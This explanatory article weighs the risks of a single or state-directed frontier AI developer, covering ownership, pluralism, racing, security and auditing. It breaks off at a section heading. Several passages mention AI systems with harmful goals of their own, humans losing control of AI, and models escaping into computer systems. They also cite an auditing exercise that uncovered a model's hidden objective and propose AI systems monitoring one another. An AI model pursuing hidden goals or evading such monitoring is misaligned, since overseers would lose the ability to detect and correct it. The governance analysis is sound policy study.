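# Risks of concentrating AI development in one state-directed or single producer

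## What is a single or state-directed AI producer?

In AI policy, a single developer is the only organisation allowed or able to build frontier models within a country, an alliance or the world. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer is state-directed if a government tells it what to produce, whoever owns it. The two ideas are often combined because most people who want a single developer imagine a national laboratory, a nationalised company or a body that several states own jointly. Many of them are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and they worry about accidents, arms races or private power.

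Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about history, religion, medicine and elections, so whoever controlled the only developer might control much of what those people read. How serious this would be depends partly on what determines a model's answers.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer sets the weights by running the model over a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of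 the probability the model gave the actual token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

A model trained on trillions of words learns grammar and facts. It also picks up the attitudes in the text, very roughly in proportion to how common they are. The developer's engineers therefore influence what the model learns when they decide which sources to copy, what to discard as junk and how much weight to give each language. They are limited by copyright law and by what text exists, which authors and censors have already shaped.

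A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then has people or another model compare pairs of answers, and trains it to produce the kind rated better. Developers make most of their deliberate choices about the model's conduct at this stage, such as when to decline a request, whether to take a side on abortion, and how to describe a disputed border. Many developers write down their aims in a model specification, also called a constitution, and senior staff decide what it contains. Hired raters judge many of the individual comparisons, and their own views can influence the model.

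The remaining controls don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's conversation and usually hidden from the user. The developer writes one for its own app, and businesses that build products on the model write their own. An employee can change a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas a new pretraining run takes months and a lot of money. Filters are separate programs that check the question, the answer or both, and block what they catch. Whoever runs the service, who may not be the developer, chooses the filters. Some firms publish their weights, which lets anyone with the hardware write a new system prompt, remove the filters or continue the post-training.

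### Number, ownership and direction

The number of AI developers, who owns them and who directs their output can each change independently, but people who talk about "nationalising AI" tend to conflate them.

| Arrangement | Developers | Owners | Who directs the output | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms under light rules | Several | Private investors | Each firm for itself | United States |
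| Firms under one state's content law | Several | Mostly private investors | Each firm, inside limits that the state sets | China |
| Firms with a minority state shareholder | Several | Private investors plus a state fund or state-backed body | Depends on the votes and vetoes that come with the shares | xAI, DeepSeek |
| One national project | One | The state, or a company under contract to it | The government, unless the law stops it | Proposals only |
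| One multilateral project | One | Several states jointly | Whatever body the treaty sets up | Proposals only |

China is the clearest example of a state directing AI development across many producers. Its many AI companies compete with one another, and most are private. Yet in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes the Communist Party as in command, setting long-term strategy and steering the firms towards state goals, even though the interests of the firms and the state do not always overlap. Chinese law also limits what any public chatbot may say.

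State shareholdings in AI companies are already fairly common, but it is hard to judge from a shareholding alone how much control a state has. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In October, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. What a shareholder can do with a stake depends on its terms. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two designs now under discussion: non-voting shares, which would pass AI profits to citizens, and golden shares, which would give a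 government a veto when public safety is at risk. A single golden share could therefore let a state stop a release, even though owning a fifth of the company in non-voting shares would give it no say in decisions.

A government can also pressure a company it doesn't own. During a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Segal interprets this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. The military was using Anthropic's model Claude in operations at the time. The dispute was about how the customer could use the model, but a buyer or regulator could apply similar pressure over the opinions in its answers.

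The three questions are separate, but they affect one another. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firewalls between the roles. He worries about lenient regulation as much as interference, because a state that profits from a firm may stop investigating it. He proposes making public ownership passive. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares instead of the ministry that regulates or buys the systems, its votes would be capped or suspended, and rules on content would come only from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts. "The state should not decide what artificial intelligence is allowed to say," he writes. This seems a sound way to keep ownership separate from direction, but it depends on the government honouring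 its own firewalls, which critics of public ownership doubt it would do.

### Ideological direction and pluralism

Ideological direction is the deliberate steering of a producer's output towards or away from political or moral positions that an authority has chosen. A slant alone is weak evidence of ideological direction. A model may lean left on taxation because its training text or its raters did, without anybody having intended it.

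A document that names the position, such as a statute, contract clause, specification or leaked system prompt, is much better evidence. Without one, tests can still provide some evidence. If a model discusses one government's massacres freely but declines to discuss another's, it is hard to believe the difference is accidental when it appeared just after an official complaint, or when the model's versions for two countries differ exactly where the two governments do. Testers also have to look beyond refusals for fluent answers that leave out the one fact that matters. These are harder to count and probably mislead more, since the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

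Pluralism means that people can get differing views from independent sources and no single authority decides which are available. It is a property of the whole supply of models, so testing one model cannot establish it. Counting companies cannot establish it either, because five models trained on much the same web pages may give similar answers and make the same errors, a tendency known as homogenisation. Better evidence would be that answers to contested questions differ between developers, and that a user refused by one model can get help from another. Pluralism also requires that no single office could close off all the sources at once, which is hard to check because such a power may leave no trace until someone uses it.

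Ideological direction and pluralism are not simple opposites. If the owner of one of five AI companies pushes its model towards his own politics, that is ideological direction, but pluralism may survive largely intact. Conversely, a lone developer could train its model to present half a dozen views on abortion fairly. Readers would then have variety, but only for as long as the developer chose to allow it, which falls short of pluralism in the sense used here.

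### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Several firms build frontier models, and no state has merged them. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Their competitors include Meta and SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek and others in China. Governments provide far less funding than private investors. According to Segal, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out defence spending and uses different years, but the gap is about thirty to one, so private investment would still be well ahead after large corrections.

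In June, the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior US officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares to the government, perhaps to pay a dividend to every American household. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, but added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the idea to President Trump in 2025 and that Anthropic was not part of the talks (CNA, *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*). Trump told reporters the next day that his team would "look into" it (The Straits Times, *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*). By July, Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. No transfer of shares appears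 to have followed.

There is a precedent in the chip industry. In 2025 the US government converted $11.1 billion of subsidy into a stake of nearly 10% in Intel. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) notes that this passive stake came without board seats. Kalash cites reports that India's government could similarly take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

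Senator Bernie Sanders's planned American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. If the shares carried ordinary votes, one fund could gain enough influence to direct all three rival developers, even though they would remain separate companies. Buntz also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by its government, any more than Americans trust Huawei. Marcus may be overstating this, but foreign customers have no easy way to verify that a government stake is passive, and they might reasonably assume it isn't.

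Meanwhile, the administration has mostly relied on voluntary oversight. An executive order of 2 June invites but does not require developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Buntz reports that Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day window after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to object. At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

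US officials met the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should meet by the same date to review compliance. These milestones concern matters such as models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and none covers what a model may say about politics. The nearest thing to a federal rule on that is a policy of seeking ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy.

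The Super Intelligence Force, the body behind the meeting, is a coordinating group that does not build anything, though its name could suggest otherwise. Trump put it under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in October, and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. It may also recommend legally requiring laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which dates from November, targets foreign interference and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something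 called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The Genesis Mission looks more like a state AI project, and its backers compare its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to link AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific research. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, says it is not an effort to train a bigger chatbot. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The trade outlet MeriTalk later put the total at 297 and reported that teams typically own their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them. Companies such as Google supply computing and models. The state funds many organisations and is also their customer, which is nearly the opposite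 of a single developer.

People outside government disagree about outright nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer, writing for the think tank R Street, argues that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership, and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects both for AI. Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, if the word covers equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. By that definition, most of the defence industry is nationalised too. Even if the government fully took over the AI companies, it would still have to decide whether to merge them, and a merger would need separate arguments.

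## Why do some people want one developer?

The strongest arguments for a merger are about safety. Their proponents expect AI to become so powerful, perhaps within a few years, that competition between developers would be dangerous. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that the leading laboratories would merge under the US government "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that he didn't know and that it seemed unlikely on the current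 trajectory.

Other supporters distrust the companies' owners or want the public to share the profits. These are reasons to change who owns the companies, but less obviously reasons to have a single developer.

### Less racing between firms

A company that expects a rival to release a stronger model next month has a reason to cut its safety testing short. Even cautious managers may do this if they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win. Every firm may then take risks it would avoid if it were alone. A single developer would not face this pressure from domestic rivals.

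In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western firms, but they doubt that the reduction would be large. Teams inside the merged project could still race one another. Competition can also make AI safer, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers quickly notice that a chatbot is rude but have little chance of noticing that it would help someone make a pathogen.

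How much a merger would achieve also depends on what else a government could do. If it could make several firms test their models properly before release, it might get most of the benefit without merging them.

### A longer lead and time to pause

Supporters also argue that a merger would help the US speed up now, in its race against China, so that it can slow down later. Many think the most dangerous period will fall between AI that matches human experts and AI that far surpasses them. Developers could by then use AI systems for safety research, so a month's delay would allow much more safety work than it would today. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that even pauses of a few months each could be very valuable. But a country that fears being overtaken can pause only while its lead lasts.

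For example, suppose that several American firms would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China would reach it in 30. The US could pause for six months before China caught up. If the American firms merged, combined their chips and got there in 18 months, the US could pause for twelve months. But if China responded by merging its own developers and also saved six months, the US lead would shrink back to six months, and both countries would enter the dangerous period six months earlier, with less time to prepare.

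Hadshar and Davidson think China might well respond like this. It might centralise faster than the US, which would shrink the American lead. The US project could also lose time to bureaucracy, weaker innovation, or Chinese obstruction such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, however long its lead. Hadshar and Davidson say it is unclear whether a merger would increase or reduce racing between the two countries, but their best guess is an increase.

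More recent work supports this view. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Outsiders can easily misjudge Beijing's intentions, but if this reading of China is right, an American national project might start the race it was supposed to win. Rendall et al. warn that such a race could end with the US being overtaken, a war, or humans losing control of the AI systems.

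Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The paper compares this scenario with three others and rates the risks in each, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

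| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private firms under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. In the top two rows, a national project does better on misuse, because one institution can apply safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading, but worse on war and lock-in. The risk of losing control stays high, since the project would still be racing. Barnett and Scher would prefer to build the means for an international halt and then use them. So even people who are extremely worried about AI may reject a single developer if they doubt that it would use its lead to slow down.

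### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report calling for tighter security, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot resist all-out espionage without government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that the private sector may be unable to secure very powerful AI, but it takes no position on centralisation and warns that a careless central project could harm national security more than the status quo does.

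Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that spies have penetrated the laboratories. If it is true, it is a strong reason to tighten security at every laboratory but a weaker reason to merge them. Unless new vetting caught them, the spies might move into the merged project with their colleagues, where they would be closer to the weights of the best models.

Hadshar and Davidson think that, other things being equal, a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and it would probably have access to the government's best security. But some ways of breaking in depend on the total number of employees and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a merged project that grew much bigger than its predecessors combined could be easier to break into.

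A merged project would also be a more attractive target. A foreign state could concentrate its best hackers and agents on it, and might attack before its defences were ready. Stronger defences would still stop many less capable thieves, such as criminal groups, so a merger would probably slow the spread of dangerous models. The security argument is weakest against China, the country its supporters usually have in mind, because China is among the most capable attackers and a merger would give it an even stronger motive to attack.

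The US government could instead provide security for several companies or require them to meet a very high standard. Companies might comply because so much revenue would be at stake. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this wouldn't work, but they say they aren't security experts and could be wrong about this. The case for a merger would be considerably stronger if only one project could be made secure enough.

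### Pooled computing power

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and each developer now trains its own models. If three firms of equal size combined their chips, they could in theory use three times as much computing power for one model, or train a model of today's size in a third of the time. In practice they would gain less, because the work doesn't divide perfectly and the firms also need chips to serve their customers.

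Supporters often compare the possible scale of a single AI project to that of the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, which does not recommend such a project, puts the original's cost at 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. Lawfare puts the modern equivalent at about $100 billion a year. American private investment in AI was already $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, so government spending on the historical scale would add a similar amount. Much of any dramatic speed-up would therefore have to come from combining chips that companies already own.

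Pooling could also save resources. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call for public control, partly because rival companies keep paying for competing training runs. They would limit training according to its costs and its benefit to the public. This aim differs from extending a lead over China. A merged developer that put all the chips into one enormous model would save little money or electricity.

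Some people go further and say that rising costs will eventually leave only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply with a simple calculation. Suppose customers spend *R* on AGI and each developer must spend *C* on training. Two developers that split the market equally would each receive *R*/2, so both could cover their costs if *R* were more than 2*C*. For *n* developers, the condition is *R* > *nC*. This is optimistic because competition usually lowers prices, and hence *R*, but even very expensive training need not produce a monopoly if revenue is large enough. A monopoly might still be cheaper for society because it would pay for training only once, unless competition produced enough innovation to justify the extra expense.

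### Public control and a share of the gains

Some people want democratic control of AI because a few executives and investors now make decisions that could affect everyone, and they answer mainly to one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this point to an extreme case in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. Company boards were not designed to control political power and have never been tested at it, whereas democratic government has at least been tested for a long time. A chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, a small group of large shareholders would be in charge.

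According to the same note, however, a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over. Public ownership would remove that outside check, unless courts, legislators or other countries could replace it. The note says only that this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that governments should build AGI.

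Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI and Anthropic may fail as investments, because new models lose their value within months and Chinese competitors give away similar ones. If that happens, they want the US to turn both companies into public agencies. Bodies like the national laboratories would do the research under congressional oversight, while local or regional utilities could run the data centres. The models could be open to inspection, use only properly licensed training data and carry no advertising. Staff would get civil-service pay, and anyone who objected could leave for any remaining private laboratories. The proposal therefore allows for competitors, and its main benefits come from public ownership. The agencies may also have trouble keeping researchers, which would matter a lot if the private laboratories were less careful.

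Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes taking the companies without compensation and without waiting for a market failure. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, and calls this a question of sovereignty. He argues that the owners cannot be trusted, citing a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model expected to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission to do harm below it, which is unfair because other laws would still apply. But the example does show an AI company helping to write the rules for its own industry.

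The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett add that the public deserves a dividend from AI, because public money paid for much of the research behind it and the models learned from text that millions of people wrote. Vikram Khanna sets out their case in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* (2026) but argues against it, doubting that state laboratories would match the rapid trial and error of private ones.

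A government can share in AI companies' profits without running the companies, and neither of two proposals for doing so requires a merger. The passive public fund that Kalash proposes could spend its returns on retraining workers or on giving schools and small businesses access to AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a fund with more influence, whose shares would carry votes, board seats and the power to block decisions that the government considers bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan.

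Thierer objects to all forms of government ownership, including small stakes. In his essay for the R Street Institute, he describes a market as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and customers' choices show which ones work. Under public ownership, officials would have to decide which companies, technical methods and uses deserved support. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials. His most concrete example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government could similarly keep a failing AI project alive.

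He also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to reform it in the late 1970s, concluded that it had become so protective of existing airlines that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. But the board regulated many private companies and owned none, so the case counts against closely regulating several AI developers at least as much as it counts against having a single public developer.

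The more basic disagreement is about speed. Thierer values competition because it produces new technology quickly, but people who fear a race to superintelligence want that technology to arrive more slowly. His argument is strong if AI is much like earlier technologies, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a badly timed breakthrough could kill everyone.

### A monopoly shared by several states

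MacAskill proposes an international project meant to have the advantages of a monopoly without giving one country control. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The US and eight allies would found the project and ban anyone else on their territory from training an AI system with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without its approval. One or more companies would build the project's systems under contract.

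A monopoly of this kind could slow down at the dangerous stage without worrying about rivals inside the coalition. It could develop medical uses before military ones, for example, and ban some uses. The members would share the cost and the profits. They would reserve a tenth of the equity for all countries that kept to the rules, including those outside the project, partly to give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or start a rival programme. The US would gain foreign money and talent, and a more secure supply of chips.

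MacAskill tentatively considers the plan feasible and desirable, but he notes that no one has tried such an arrangement for a technology like this. He worries that it could be slow, make poor decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has also become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that companies will make AI do what people intend for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes make a monopoly less necessary, because a few months' pause is worth less if progress is gradual, and competition does less harm if customers already pay for reliable systems.

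### The nuclear analogy

People often argue for a single developer by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Baig and Annett point out that states everywhere control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs. Aschenbrenner says that "random CEOs" should not have "the nuclear button".

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, finds the comparison useful in one respect. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) agrees that it is dangerous for one person to make such consequential decisions, and says the heads of AI companies make them when they release powerful models. But in the US, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Polls suggest most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Copying the American nuclear system would therefore transfer the decision from a chief executive to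 a president, without requiring anyone else to agree.

Gibbons also explains where the comparison fails. A nuclear weapon does damage when a government launches it, whereas an AI model is more likely to do damage after its release, when many people can use it and a few have malicious aims. Putting all development in one institution won't prevent this if the institution sells access to the public. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the strategic value of AI increases by degrees, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. That makes it harder to say when anyone has won an AI race, or when a project set up to win one should end.

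A government could probably enforce a monopoly on training frontier models for some time, because training one still requires a huge number of advanced chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find. Barnett and Scher caution that the need for so many chips could change. Khanna argues that governments can fence off uranium but not code, which has already spread to millions of laptops. This is true of models that people can download, but less true of the next frontier model.

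### Regulating several firms instead

The main alternative is to leave several developers in place and regulate the dangerous parts of their work. A government could set security standards, require safety tests, and make every developer get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson mention central approval as a way to stop firms from lowering their standards to compete. The approving body would have great power over the pace of development, but it would not have to build the models or own the companies.

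Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for more state involvement in September, though neither mentioned nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects them of wanting protection from copyright lawsuits and financial trouble. He may be right, but a rule that slows every firm equally could still be good.

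Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad. They tentatively guess it would be bad overall, because they expect modest gains in safety that would be outweighed by the concentration of power. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put the risk at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power in exchange for a real chance to slow development.

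Hadshar and Davidson also say they could be wrong if regulation turned out to be unlikely to restrain the firms. Their analysis dates from December 2024, with an update in March 2025, and the worry remains because the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is still voluntary. But they note that good regulation and a good central project both require a competent US government. If it failed to regulate several companies, there would be less reason to trust it to run the only project.

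## What can go wrong with one developer that would not go wrong with several?

Critics attribute censorship, coups, poor work and other problems to having a single developer, but some of these could happen with any number of developers. A government that bans discussion of a massacre, for example, can impose the ban on five companies as well as on one. It therefore helps to ask whether each alleged problem would also occur with several developers under the same government, and in some cases simple arithmetic gives much of the answer.

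### Some failures and total failure

Suppose each developer fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. Failing might mean releasing a dangerous system or suppressing the truth about some subject. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that they all fail is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1 and there are five developers, the chance that at least one fails is 41% and the chance that they all fail is 0.001%. With a single developer, both chances are 10%.

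Whether the smallest or the largest contribution matters depends on the kind of harm. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), an article on the economics of public goods, describes two ways in which individual efforts can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If each landowner on a coast builds a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, everyone benefits from the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

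Protection from a catastrophic accident follows the weakest-link rule, because one dangerous release may be enough to kill millions of people. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of failure, five developers are about four times as risky as one, and each would have to cut its chance of failure to about 2% to bring the total risk back down to 10%. Access to uncensored answers is closer to a best-shot good, because a reader needs only one model that answers truthfully. Here a single developer would have to cut its chance of failure from one in ten to one in 100,000 to do as well as the five.

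The best-shot comparison overstates the advantage of having five developers, because it assumes that readers can find and recognise the honest model. Many people use whichever assistant came with their phone. If five developers split the public equally and nobody switches, on average 10% of people get the suppressed version, the same as with one developer. But with one developer, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets it. With five, there is a 41% chance that some people get it but almost no chance that everyone does, so the people who know what happened can tell the others.

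### When developers fail together

This model's least realistic assumption is that developers fail independently. Suppose instead that on some fraction of subjects, a common cause makes all five developers succeed or all five fail, with a 10% chance that they fail, and that on the rest they fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 10% |
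| Five, fully independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five, common cause on 10% of subjects | 38% | 1% |
| Five, common cause on half of subjects | 25% | 5% |
| Five, common cause on all subjects | 10% | 10% |

If their failures are fully correlated, five developers behave like one. In the row where a common cause affects only a tenth of subjects, total failure is about a thousand times more likely than under full independence, even though the chance of at least one failure is almost the same. Competition may therefore lose most of its value as a protection against censorship while the developers still look quite different from one another.

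Several developers can still fail in the same way if they share a cause, such as a content law, similar training text, or an official who can call all their chief executives. If the official always gets his way, having more developers makes no difference on the subject he calls about. Several developers under one government are useful mainly where the government has no power to direct them, or where using that power is difficult enough that it leaves some of them alone.

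The model also assumes that *p* is the same for every arrangement, which is unlikely. A merger could lower *p* by ending a race between firms, or raise it by removing the rivals who would have noticed a mistake. The arithmetic can't show which effect is larger.

### The urn argument

Some readers of Forethought's note on a single Western project replied that it had overlooked the weakest-link problem. They compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous inventions. Some balls are AI systems that do what people intend, and others are systems with harmful goals of their own. More projects mean more draws, which makes it more likely that at least one project builds a harmful system.

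The argument against having several developers holds only if a hostile system does more harm than a well-behaved one can prevent. Supporters think it does, because destroying is generally easier than protecting. People are easy to kill, criminals can extort them by threatening their families, and some new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, seem to favour the attacker. If a well-behaved system appears three months before a hostile one, it may not have time to build adequate defences. Supporters would rather have one carefully controlled process that inspects each system, uses the well-behaved ones for safety research, and builds another only when the odds of a good result have improved.

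They make a similar point about theft. Suppose a foreign state has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there were three projects, it might have to divide its hackers among them, which could cut its chance against each to 33%. It would still have about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. For three projects to be as safe as the single one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much extra security several developers might need. The theft would be less worrying if the state got only the weights of the least capable model.

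The main reply to the urn argument is that each project is also another attempt to make AI safe. One careful laboratory might find a method that works and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, which could persuade all the others to change course. Suppose two of five laboratories make safe AI. That could be better than relying on one laboratory with a two-in-five chance of success, provided the two can help contain or convert the other three. Supporters of the urn argument doubt that companies would share such valuable secrets with their competitors.

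Whether one good AI system can make up for several bad ones probably depends on how capable they are. While AI systems are too weak to do irreversible damage, the benefit of evidence and methods from one good laboratory may outweigh the harm from a careless one. The harm could outweigh the benefit once a single system can design weapons capable of killing most people.

The urn argument is about the number of risky systems, so it does not by itself support having a single developer. One developer that trains five models also draws from the urn five times, although it can study each ball before drawing again. A licensing office could limit the draws of several companies. A supporter of the urn argument would call strict licensing a form of centralisation because a central body decides who may train what. But an office with powers over only dangerous capabilities could reduce the number of draws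 and still leave readers with several sources.

### No rival to expose malpractice

Rival developers have staff who know how to test a frontier model and comparable systems to help them, and they could gain customers by finding something wrong. Forethought expects that merging these developers into one would remove most of the organisations with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. The merged developer would also lose a commercial reason to assure customers that its model serves them rather than the developer.

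Journalists and academics could still test a single developer's public model, and a government could appoint auditors, but their job would be harder if the developer's technology were far ahead of theirs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams that could examine its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. So auditors of a single developer would depend heavily on the access it gave them. Auditors today do too, but a developer with competitors may find it embarrassing to refuse access that the others allow.

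Rivals can't always be relied on to expose each other's faults either. Exposing a fault is a best-shot good, meaning one public report is enough, so each company may hope that another will do it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would leave the work to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines the result. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. A developer that can win its rival's customers gains from reporting a fault, which should help. That gain may not be enough if the fault is a slant that the government wanted, since reporting it would bring the developer into conflict with its own regulator.

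Even when developers keep quiet, a tester can put the same question to all the rival models and look for an answer that leaves something out. With only one domestic model, the tester could still compare its answers with books, archives, foreign models or its own earlier versions. This works tolerably well for old events, but badly for something that happened last week or a question that requires a model to analyse thousands of documents, because there may be no human answer to compare against. Rival models also share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

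Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden suggest that AI systems from different developers could automatically monitor one another in the most sensitive uses, in government and the armed forces. If one developer had a large lead, no other developer's systems would be good enough to monitor the leader's.

### Nowhere for users or staff to go

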